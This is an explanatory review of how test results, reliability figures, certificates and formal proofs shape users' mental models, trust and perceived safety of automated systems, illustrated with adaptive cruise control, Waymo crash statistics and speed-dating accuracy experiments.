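# How Testing and Reliability Information Shapes Users' Mental Models and Perceived Safety of Automated Systems

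## Mental models, trust and perceived safety

Adaptive cruise control holds a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead while the driver stays responsible for the driving. Suppose a driver has used it for some months and believes it will brake for any vehicle in its path, including one that had already stopped before it came into view. Her car's system, however, responds only to moving traffic. She hasn't discovered her mistake because the car ahead of her has always been moving. Her belief is part of her mental model of the system, which is her internal picture of what it does, how it works and when it will fail. Everyone who uses an automated system has such a picture, whether the system follows traffic, invests savings or drafts letters.

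The people who build and certify these systems usually know more about their failures than the people who use them. Sharing some of their test results, failure counts and, sometimes, mathematical proofs seems an obvious way to correct users' mistaken beliefs. Researchers have studied whether users who get this information picture the system more accurately, feel safer, and use it. These outcomes can change in different directions. If the driver learned that her car ignores stopped vehicles, she should feel less safe because she would understand the car more accurately.

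### What a mental model is

The idea of mental models comes from the psychology of reasoning. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) credits it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time to anticipate events and decide what to do. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that predicts tides correctly but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Johnson-Laird later developed a separate theory, in which people understand a description by building a model whose structure corresponds, as far as possible, to the situation.

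According to that theory, people's first, intuitive models represent what is true in a possibility and leave out what is false. Adding what is false takes deliberate effort, and people who don't make that effort make confident mistakes. Similarly, a driver can picture her car braking without picturing the times it won't, though the parallel is only suggestive because Johnson-Laird and Ragni study inferences from sentences, not people's models of machines.

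In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman describes watching people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators. Although they were reasonably experienced, they distrusted the machines or their own understanding of them. They pressed the clear button several times on calculators that did not need clearing. One woman wrote partial results on paper because she was unsure what the clear button erased and feared losing what she had stored in the calculator's memory.

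Norman concluded from these sessions, and from looser observation of people using text editors, cameras and aircraft, that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, especially of a system they have not used for a while, and have little ability to "run" a model in their heads to predict what will happen next. They also confuse similar devices, which matters for a driver who changes cars or who learned on an older kind of cruise control. Norman thought some of this behavior was reasonable. Clearing a calculator three times, for example, works on every calculator, so the user does not have to remember which one needs it. A mental model has to be workable, and an inaccurate one may serve for years. His evidence comes from observation rather than experiment, so it is better at showing that these faults exist than at showing how common they are.

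A functional mental model is knowledge of how to use a system and what it will do, while a structural mental model is knowledge of how it works inside. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to Kulesza and colleagues, who drew it when they studied how people understand recommendation systems. Rismani and colleagues describe structural knowledge as building on functional knowledge. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) calls functional models "shallow" and structural models "deep".

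The driver's mistake is functional because she is wrong about what the car will do. Telling her that the system does not brake for stationary vehicles would correct it. Structural knowledge, such as how the system picks out the vehicle to follow, might also correct it, with the advantage that she could work out this rule and perhaps others that nobody had told her. However, Norman doubted how well people can run their mental models, and understanding a system may make people overconfident. Rismani and colleagues found that participants who learned how an AI writing assistant works understood it better but left more errors in their letters.

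### How researchers measure mental models

Researchers cannot observe a user's mental model directly, so they have to infer it. Norman's notation distinguishes the system, *t*, from three models. The conceptual model, *C(t)*, is an accurate account of the system, such as a designer or teacher would give. The user's mental model is *M(t)*, and the researcher's inferred version of it is *C(M(t))*. A test of understanding compares *C(M(t))* with *C(t)*, so a low score may mean that the user is wrong, that the researcher misread the user, or that the researcher worked from a poor account of the system.

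Researchers usually measure mental models with a questionnaire that has right and wrong answers. Manser, Campbell and colleagues, in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, gave one to 48 people who rode in simulated self-driving cars. Some questions covered operation, such as how to turn the system on and off. Others were multiple-choice and described a driving situation, then asked what the driver would do first or how the car would respond. The options for the car's response matched different levels of automation, from simple assistance to full self-driving, so a wrong choice could also reveal what kind of system the person had in mind. A question about a stopped vehicle would expose the cruise-control driver's error, but only if the researchers thought to include one.

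A second approach is to ask people how well they understand a system. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) did this for software that invests customers' money. It measured the "perceived precision" of people's mental models, meaning how sure they are that they know how the system works, what it is for and what its limits are.

Self-rated understanding and a questionnaire score can differ because the score depends on an answer key, while the self-rating depends only on the person's own judgment. The cruise-control driver could give herself full marks for understanding and still fail the question that matters. People can also underrate their understanding, as Norman found with people who felt uncertain about knowledge that was complete and correct. Tausch and colleagues point out that people can report confidence from the first minute, but nobody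 can judge how adequate a user's model is until the user has had experience with the system. They also expected assurance, meaning evidence that a system is fit for use, to raise this confidence. A certificate could well do so without helping the user predict what the system will do. When a study reports better "understanding" after people read about testing, the word may refer to either measure.

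A user who scores well on a multiple-choice questionnaire has recognised the right answers at a desk, but she may not recall them on the motorway in the two or three seconds before she has to brake.

Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list the other methods in use: interviews, thinking aloud, asking people to teach the system to someone else, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting. Each method makes different assumptions about what a mental model is, so results are hard to compare. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a separate review of 88 empirical studies, describes the concept as fragmented and the methods as diverse. As an example of the practical stakes, Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent, an AI program that works on files by itself, cannot read the files on a project's "ignore"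 list. If the belief is wrong, the programmer may send confidential data to an outside company. Asking generally whether the programmer understands the agent would probably not reveal this mistake, and a prediction test would reveal it only if the researcher already suspected it.

### Safety, trust, reliance and adoption

Five further terms recur in this research, and authors often run them together.

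| Term | Meaning | The cruise-control driver |
|---|---|---|
| Measured safety | How often harm occurs, according to tests or records | The crash rate of cars with the feature switched on |
| Perceived safety | How safe a person feels or judges a system to be | She feels at ease as she nears a queue |
| Trust | The attitude that a system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something | She expects the car to stop, and knows what a crash would cost her |
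| Reliance | What the user does: following, delegating, not checking | She keeps her foot off the brake |
| Adoption | Starting to use a system and continuing to use it | She pays for the feature and still switches it on a year later |

This section uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely cited review. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Two studies that both report "trust" may therefore have measured different steps in this sequence.

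Users' trust in an automated system does not always match their reliance on it, even in ordinary situations. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, because switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand, or because a mistake would be too serious. Someone in a hurry may follow a system's advice without trusting it. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer trust from behaviour alone, or predict behaviour from a trust questionnaire.

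Perceived safety is harder to separate from trust, and researchers do not always try to do so. On the trust scale of Manser and colleagues, people report whether they agree that highly automated vehicles are generally safer than human-operated ones. That is a judgement of safety, so if it counts towards a trust score, a finding that people who feel safer also trust more would hold partly because of how trust was measured.

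Whether trust or distrust is appropriate depends on what the system can do, and Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, while undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name the corresponding errors in behaviour. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misplaced trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by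 contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Trust can also suit a system overall but be wrong in a situation that matters. Lee and See use the term specificity for how closely a person's trust follows a system's separate functions and its changes from one moment to the next. Adaptive cruise control may keep its distance from moving cars very well but fail to handle stopped ones. A driver who trusts it highly in both situations may be right for nearly all of her time on the road, but her trust lacks specificity, and an average trust score would not show this.

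Judging whether users' trust is well calibrated requires a standard to compare it with, and good standards are hard to find. In *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) asked the three engineers behind an experimental self-driving car to rate from one to five how reliably it would handle nine urban situations. They then put 62 people in a driving simulator, paused each scene just before the critical moment, and asked how sure they were that the vehicle could handle it. Participants' trust matched the engineers' ratings in only four of the nine situations. This method is useful for finding overtrust and undertrust in specific situations, but its standard is weak because the car was still in development and the engineers' ratings were judgements rather than test results.

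Walker and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system, in a defined environment, will perform as its designers expect. If the designers of the cruise control never meant it to respond to stopped vehicles, it performs as they expect when it drives on towards one. It could therefore have an excellent reliability figure, and the driver could read that figure as support for her mistaken belief that it responds to stopped vehicles.

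### From information to use

In the proposed chain linking these concepts, information about a system changes the user's mental model, the changed model affects how safe the system seems, and that judgement affects whether and how the person uses it. Manser and colleagues propose a similar chain, in which mental models influence safety through trust. Each link is a hypothesis that needs its own test, and there are reasons to doubt every one.

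Users may not notice the information, or may notice it without changing their minds. It may also make them feel safer without changing their mental model. Tausch and colleagues draw on a theory of persuasion in which people can process a message with little thought, so that a seal works as a general sign of quality. In other cases the mental model improves and perceived safety falls, as it should for a driver who had felt too safe. Someone who thinks a system is perfectly safe may still leave it switched off because she likes driving. Using a system also shapes the mental model. Norman's users kept revising their models as they worked, and a person who avoids a system gets no such practice.

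The subject of the information also matters. Lee and See distinguish performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Test results and reliability figures describe performance. The cruise-control driver lacks a fact about purpose, which a better performance figure will not supply.

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes the early part of the chain in most detail. Its trustworthiness assessment model starts from psychological accounts of how people judge one another. People cannot see someone's extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. In the same way, users have to infer a system's actual trustworthiness from cues such as an accuracy figure in the manual, an output that turns out to be wrong, the look of the interface,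 a label, a company's logo or a colleague's opinion. The user's conclusion is the system's perceived trustworthiness.

How well a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness depends on four conditions. The cue must be relevant. A record of performance on the task is relevant, while a brand's popularity mostly is not. The cue must also be available to the user, who must detect it and then interpret and weight it correctly, which Schlicker and colleagues call utilization. In the cruise-control example, the carmaker might have tested the car against stationary vehicles but published nothing, leaving the cue unavailable. It might have put a warning deep in a manual that the driver never opened, so she did not detect it. Or she might have read that the system detects vehicles ahead and wrongly taken this to include parked ones. She also experiences smooth braking every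 morning, and Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than large-scale testing did.

Cues also differ in origin. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) separates cues that come from a model or its development, such as performance metrics, from those that come from social and organisational processes outside it, which would include a certificate from an independent body. Designers should watch for prominent but irrelevant cues of either origin, which shape trust without reflecting the system's merits. Schlicker and colleagues mention human-like features as a possible example. A designer can add them to any system, however badly it works.

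In Schlicker and colleagues' model, even actual trustworthiness is relative to a user's standards, which complicates calibration. They imagine an expert in medical diagnosis and a novice who both ask whether a system would do better than they would alone. An accuracy of 85 per cent may be enough for the novice, whereas the expert may want 95. Both can read the same figure correctly, and both can be right to reach opposite decisions about using the system. Accuracy may also vary with the person the system serves; a program that recognises skin cancer might do well on light skin and worse on dark. Actual trustworthiness therefore cannot be measured directly, and a study that tests this conceptual model must choose a stand-in for it, as Walker and colleagues did with their engineers.

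People also base their assessments of a system on other people's assessments. For example, a test engineer writes a report on an automated car, a certification body issues a label based on the report, and a buyer who sees the label recommends the car to a colleague. If the engineer never tested the car with a stopped vehicle, the colleague will not learn of that gap from the label or the recommendation.

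## What test results and reliability figures can show

Suppose a test engineer tests whether a car brakes for a stopped vehicle 100 times, and it brakes every time. This supports the conclusion that the car probably fails in fewer than about three in 100 cases like those tested, but a buyer who reads "100 tests, no failures" might think that it always stops.

### A test without failures

Call the chance of failure in one trial *p*, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances in the next. A single trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only one time in 20:

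(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If no failures occur in 100 trials, the exact 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95 per cent, and the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials gives 3 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule, which they credit to the statistician Hanley and recommend for more than 30 cases. They had in mind surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of keyhole operations. After 60 operations without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is still 5 per cent.

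The true failure rate may be far below this limit, which is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to poor decisions when people treat it as the rate itself. It recommends combining the failure-free test results with what people already know. If last year's model had the same sensors and brakes and passed 10,000 such tests, the engineer has good reason to expect far fewer than three failures in 100 tests.

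Rare failures take very long tests to measure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the benchmark rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. For injuries, which are much more common, 3.9 million miles would be enough, or about two months for the same fleet.

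Once deaths occur, the test distances required grow. The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of failures recorded, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20 per cent of the true rate needs about 96 failures. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. A smaller difference would take even longer to detect.

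The human benchmark also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022, which would cut the requirement from 275 million miles to about 224 million. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has passed 271 million driverless miles. Distances that seemed impractical in 2016 are now feasible, although the simple bound applies only if nobody died over that distance, and Waymo drove most of those miles after opening the service to the public.

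### From one step to a whole task

A reliability figure often describes a single step of a longer job. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that developers might consider a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, solved at 99 per cent accuracy. A system with the same error rate would have almost no chance of solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves.

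Meyerson and colleagues solved a multi-step puzzle without an error by checking each step rather than by finding a better language model. Their system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. By their formula, if each vote is right 99 per cent of the time and the wrong votes are independent, a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about 1 in 10,000 steps. A 100-step task then succeeds about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent if the system takes a single answer at each step. So a user who knows only the accuracy of a single answer cannot tell how often the whole system will finish the task.

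Independence is a strong assumption too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, uses the multiplication only as a baseline, because a program may recover from an error and one error may make the next more likely. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considered programs that fail at a constant rate, so that a program with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task. He later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate were constant within every task. Programs fail early on the hard tasks, so the tasks still running are mostly easy ones and the average failure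 rate falls.

### When an alarm sounds

An alarm's usefulness depends on how common faults are. Suppose an alarm catches 95 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in 5 per cent of cases without a fault. If 1 case in 100 has a fault, then 10,000 cases include 100 faults, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds in 495 of the 9,900 cases without a fault, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are real. If half of all cases had a fault, 95 per cent of its alarms would be real.

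The manufacturer could truthfully call this alarm 95 per cent accurate, since it is right in 9,500 of the 10,000 cases, but a device that never sounded would be right in 9,900. An operator who learns to doubt the alarm when it sounds is right to do so. She would be wrong to doubt it when it is silent, because only 5 of the 9,410 silent cases involve a fault.

### Why a test figure may not carry over to use

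These calculations assume that the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. Developers usually measure a machine-learning model on held-out data, which are examples kept back from its training. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, warn that real cases may look very different. In their own experiments, accuracy differed between two sets of cases. They built four models to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, and on 500 held-out participants the models were right 60, 70, 90 and 95 per cent of the time. On the 40 dates that the researchers selected for the experiments, all four models made identical predictions and were right 80 per cent of the time.

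The record may not cover some conditions. Waymo notes that the cities it serves have no significant snow, so its crash figures don't show how its cars would handle a blizzard. Similarly, miles driven before a software update are evidence about the new version only if the developer has reason to believe the update did no harm. Kalra and Paddock expected that checking each change on the road would take many millions of miles.

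An average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose an engineer tests adaptive cruise control 1,000 times, with a moving car ahead in 990 runs and a stopped one in ten. A system that hits every stopped car and no others scores 99 per cent. Breaking the average down exposes the fault but leaves fewer events in each part. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure was based on two crashes, too few to establish a difference in either direction.

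A figure like "68 per cent fewer" also depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver cannot use it to judge her own risk. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, whereas the companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so Teoh and colleagues had to judge from written accounts which incidents were comparable. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, which lowers the injury rate regardless of how well the cars drive, because there were fewer people to hurt.

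### Relative and absolute figures

A fall from five crashes per million miles to one can be reported as "80 per cent fewer crashes" or "four fewer crashes per million miles". A fall from five per billion miles to one would also be an 80 per cent reduction, but no individual driver would notice it. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, the 68 per cent reduction is a fall from 4.06 to 1.28 crashes per million miles. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, that is roughly one crash every 25 years compared with one every 78.

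Percentages can make the smaller of two benefits look larger. Waymo's figures to March 2026 show 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, but the first reduction amounts to 47 crashes avoided and the second to 707. Counts also mislead, because they grow with the distance driven. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's September total as 841 fewer injury crashes. The total had risen because the cars had driven further, while the percentage had not changed.

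The largest reported reduction in crashes may rest on the least evidence. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes around Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. Cars with the same crash rate as that driver would have none over that distance about 30 per cent of the time. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit for Atlanta of 0.56 serious crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 0.23. Waymo's record in other cities makes a rate that high unlikely, but the Atlanta figure alone does not rule it out.

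### What a test, a certificate and a proof guarantee

Testing always leaves some cases untried, but a formal proof can cover them for a precisely stated property. Suppose a bank wants to assure cautious customers that its robo-adviser, software that invests their money, will not choose risky investments.

| Assurance | What a cautious customer may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Test: 3,000 invented cautious customers, none given a risky portfolio | The software probably fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 customers like these | Customers whose answers differ from those in the test |
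| Certificate from an outside body | The body judged that the software or the bank met its standard | What the standard requires, how the body checked, and what has changed since |
| Formal proof of the property | No set of answers that counts as cautious leads to a portfolio that counts as risky | Whether those definitions fit the customer, and everything the property leaves out |

The certificate is the hardest of these to interpret because it may rest on tests, an audit of the bank's procedures or a proof. Its independent judgement is useful to customers who cannot assess the evidence themselves. In Tausch and colleagues' robo-adviser experiment, the certificate was for unbiased processes, but software can be unbiased and still give everyone equally bad advice.

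For the proof, Tausch and colleagues describe translating both the software and the desired property into logic. Their property reads, with brackets added:

for every *x*: (RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*))) and (RiskSeeking(*x*) → PossiblyHighRisk(*f*(*x*)))

Here *x* is a customer's set of answers, *f*(*x*) is the software's recommendation, and the arrow means "if … then". A program called a solver searches for a set of answers that breaks the rule. If it finds one, this counterexample gives the developers a specific fault to fix. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds even for combinations of answers no tester would have thought of, and the 3/*n* limit no longer matters for that rule. After an update, the developers can run the solver again, whereas developers who rely on road miles have to start a new record.

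Tausch and colleagues conclude that a system verified in this way can be used safely in the real world, but this conclusion is too strong. A low-risk portfolio can still lose money. A nervous customer who misreads a question may be classified as risk-seeking, and the software can then give her a risky portfolio without breaking the rule. Tausch and colleagues describe software that recommends riskier portfolios only to people who say they are comfortable with risk, but their formula doesn't cover customers who are neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking, so it would allow the software to recommend a riskier portfolio to somebody who expressed no preference. The proof is also about a logical model of the software, so it applies to the product only as far as the model matches it.

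In *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021) describe a project to build a password manager with proved properties for storing and generating passwords. They want users to understand that a verified product may still be vulnerable. A proof that the program stores passwords correctly does not protect someone who types her master password into a fake website.

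## Laboratory experiments on stated and observed reliability

A system's stated reliability is the accuracy its developer reports from tests, and its observed reliability is the accuracy a user sees while using it. The two can differ, as when a system described as 90 per cent accurate gets one case in five wrong in use. Experimenters can vary them separately to find out which one people act on. Most have measured how often people follow a system's advice and how much they say they trust it, so the results bear more directly on reliance and trust than on perceived safety.

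### Predicting second dates

Yin and colleagues set the pattern for later work with three experiments in which models predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In the first, 1,994 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made predictions about 40 real dates. For each date, they read about one of the daters, including the scores this dater had given the other person for qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and predicted whether that dater would want a second date. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their own.

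Yin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be told that a model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate, or to be given no accuracy figure. The figure, if given, also appeared beside every prediction. All participants saw the same 40 predictions about the outcomes of dates, so differences between the groups had to come from the stated figure. After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's score, which was always 80 per cent. Participants were not told the outcomes of individual dates.

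Agreement is the share of a participant's final predictions that match the model's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes their answer to match the model's. Someone who disagrees with the model on eight dates out of 20 and switches on four of them has a switching score of 50 per cent and an agreement score of 80 per cent. Switching is the more sensitive measure, because people agree with the model on many dates before they see its prediction. At the end, participants also rated from one to ten how much they had trusted the model in each half of the experiment.

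| Measure | Effect of the stated figure, first 20 dates | Effect after the score screen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switching | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

The effects in the table are given as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between participants that stated accuracy accounts for. Even before the score screen, stated accuracy explained only about 4 to 6 per cent of the differences in how people behaved. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report the same results as rates of agreement in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. People who were given no accuracy figure agreed with the model on about 75 per cent of dates, compared with about 80 per cent for people who had read that it was 90 or 95 per cent accurate.

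People who read that the model was 60 or 70 per cent accurate followed it about as often as people who read no accuracy figure, even though 60 per cent is not much better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Half the participants could earn a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer, but this made no detectable difference either.

After participants saw the score screen, the effect of the stated figure shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size. Most of the remaining differences were between people who had read 60 per cent and people who had read 90 or 95. The trust ratings are weaker evidence of this change than the behaviour, because participants rated both halves at the end, when they already knew the model's score.

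The second experiment, with 757 new participants, tested whether this result depended on the 80 per cent record. The model got 55 per cent of the first 20 dates right for some participants and all of them right for others. Within each group, the stated accuracy was either 60 or 90 per cent. Before the score screen, people who had read the higher figure followed the model more often. This difference persisted among those who then saw a perfect record, but among those who saw the 55 per cent record, people who had read 90 per cent behaved much like people who had read 60 per cent.

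Yin and colleagues could not directly compare the 55 per cent and perfect records, because the dates and predictions differed. In a third experiment, 1,042 people read that the model's accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent, then saw it get 55, 80 or 100 per cent of the first 20 dates right. Everyone saw the same predictions for the last 20. People who saw higher accuracy followed the model more and reported more trust, whichever figure they had read. The stated accuracy also mattered at every level of observed accuracy, including 55 per cent. Yin and colleagues suspect that its effect appeared this time because the two stated figures were 40 points apart instead of 30. If so, the poor record in the second experiment had weakened the effect of the stated accuracy without eliminating it.

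### Why trust rose after a disappointing score

In the first experiment, participants in all ten groups agreed with the model more often after the score screen, including those who had read that it was 95 per cent accurate and then saw it score 80 per cent. If people simply compared the model's score with its advertised accuracy, those participants should have agreed with it less often.

Yin and colleagues then examined whether people were comparing their own score with the model's stated accuracy or its observed accuracy. They picked out 176 participants whose score in the first half was higher than the model's stated accuracy but lower than its observed accuracy. For example, a participant who scored 70 per cent, with a model stated to be 60 per cent accurate that then scored 80, should have trusted the model less if she compared herself with its stated accuracy, and more if she compared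 herself with its observed accuracy. On average, these participants switched to the model's answer more often in the second half, by 11 to 23 percentage points depending on the group, though the increases in the smallest groups could have been due to chance.

The exception was the group for which the model had a stated accuracy of 90 per cent and an observed accuracy of 55 per cent. People in that group who had themselves scored below 55 per cent had reason to follow the model more, but they did not, seemingly because its accuracy fell so far short of the stated figure.

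This analysis was exploratory, and every participant saw the score screen, so practice or tiredness could also have made people follow the model more in the second half. The screen also showed participants their own scores beside the model's. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did as well as the model, so nearly everyone learned that they were worse at the task. Users of real products rarely get such a comparison, and Yin and colleagues suggest providing one by asking people to make their own predictions before they start using a model.

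He and colleagues provide further evidence that people's views of their own ability matter. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a system that was right on seven of the ten. One group saw only the advice, and a second also read that the system was 75 per cent accurate. A third read the figure with a comparison, for example that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, French trains at running on time or the AstraZeneca vaccine at protecting against covid.

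Neither the figure nor the comparison changed how often people followed the system. People who saw only the advice got 54 per cent of the applications right, those who saw the figure got 55, and those who read a comparison got 48. Always following the system would have given 70 per cent. He and colleagues think the comparison may have reminded people that the system could be wrong. Participants who knew the subject of the comparison well found it more useful, but they did not rely on the system any better. The comparisons did not help people who were less comfortable with numbers either. In a second study, 248 people each saw comparisons from several subjects, and this did not improve reliance.

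These results led He and colleagues to conclude that the difficulty comes from users overestimating their own skill, and that it would remain even if users understood the percentage better. They did not test that explanation directly, but it fits the speed-dating results, in which people followed the model more after seeing their own poor scores. The loan experiment did not show participants their own scores.

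He and colleagues found no effect from the 75 per cent figure, which does not contradict Yin and colleagues, who found little difference between 70 per cent and no figure. He and colleagues also planned their sample to detect a moderate effect, larger than the effect on agreement in the speed-dating study, so they could have missed a small one.

### Adding a confidence score

An accuracy figure is an average over many cases. Many models also give a confidence score for each case, which estimates the chance that the prediction is right. People might prefer this score because it concerns the case in front of them. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested this with 1,224 people and the same speed-dating task. They varied the model's stated accuracy (60 or 90 per cent), its observed accuracy over the first 20 dates (55 or 95 per cent) and its confidence scores, which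 were all between 0.5 and 0.8 for some people and between 0.8 and 1 for others.

Rechkemmer and Yin report their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The table gives the effects in the second half, after participants had seen the model's record.

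| Measure | High confidence scores | High stated accuracy | Good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction is right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement | None found | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching | None found | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | None found | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Confidence scores strongly affected participants' estimates of the chance that a prediction was right but had no reliable effect on their behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants could use the score as their answer to the question about belief, because both used a scale from 0 to 1. Participants may also have regarded accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

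It may have been reasonable for participants to ignore the scores. Rechkemmer and Yin used four models, and only one model's confidence was clearly related to its accuracy on the 40 dates. Each participant also saw only high scores or only low ones, and so had little chance to learn whether higher scores meant more accurate predictions. The experiment shows that generally high confidence does little to make people follow a model's predictions. It leaves open whether people would act on scores that rose and fell with the model's accuracy.

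Stated accuracy held up better here than in the earlier study. Before the score screen, its effect among people whose model had a 55 per cent record was 0.17 on both agreement and switching. Afterwards, across all participants, it was 0.15 on agreement and 0.19 on switching. Only its effect on self-reported trust dropped sharply, from 0.37 to 0.10. As in the earlier study, stated accuracy increased switching mainly when the model's record was good. A high stated accuracy seems to work best when it agrees with the performance users have already seen.

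### Does a stated figure last?

Whether a stated accuracy figure should lose influence once people see the model's results depends on how well the cases they see match the developer's test. Suppose a participant in Yin and colleagues' first experiment read that the model was 95 per cent accurate, based on 500 people, and then saw it get 16 out of 20 cases right. Pooling the two records gives (475 + 16) ÷ 520, or 94.4 per cent. For a participant who read 60 per cent, the pooled figure is (300 + 16) ÷ 520, or 60.8 per cent. If the 20 dates had been a fair sample, both participants should have barely changed their estimates, so the sharp drop in the figure's effect would mean that people gave the 20 cases far too much weight.

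However, they had some reason to doubt that the sample was fair, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right less than 2 per cent of the time. The suspicion would have been correct, because the researchers had hand-picked the dates. A record of 55 per cent gives much stronger grounds for suspicion. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so a sensible user would stop believing the advertised figure.

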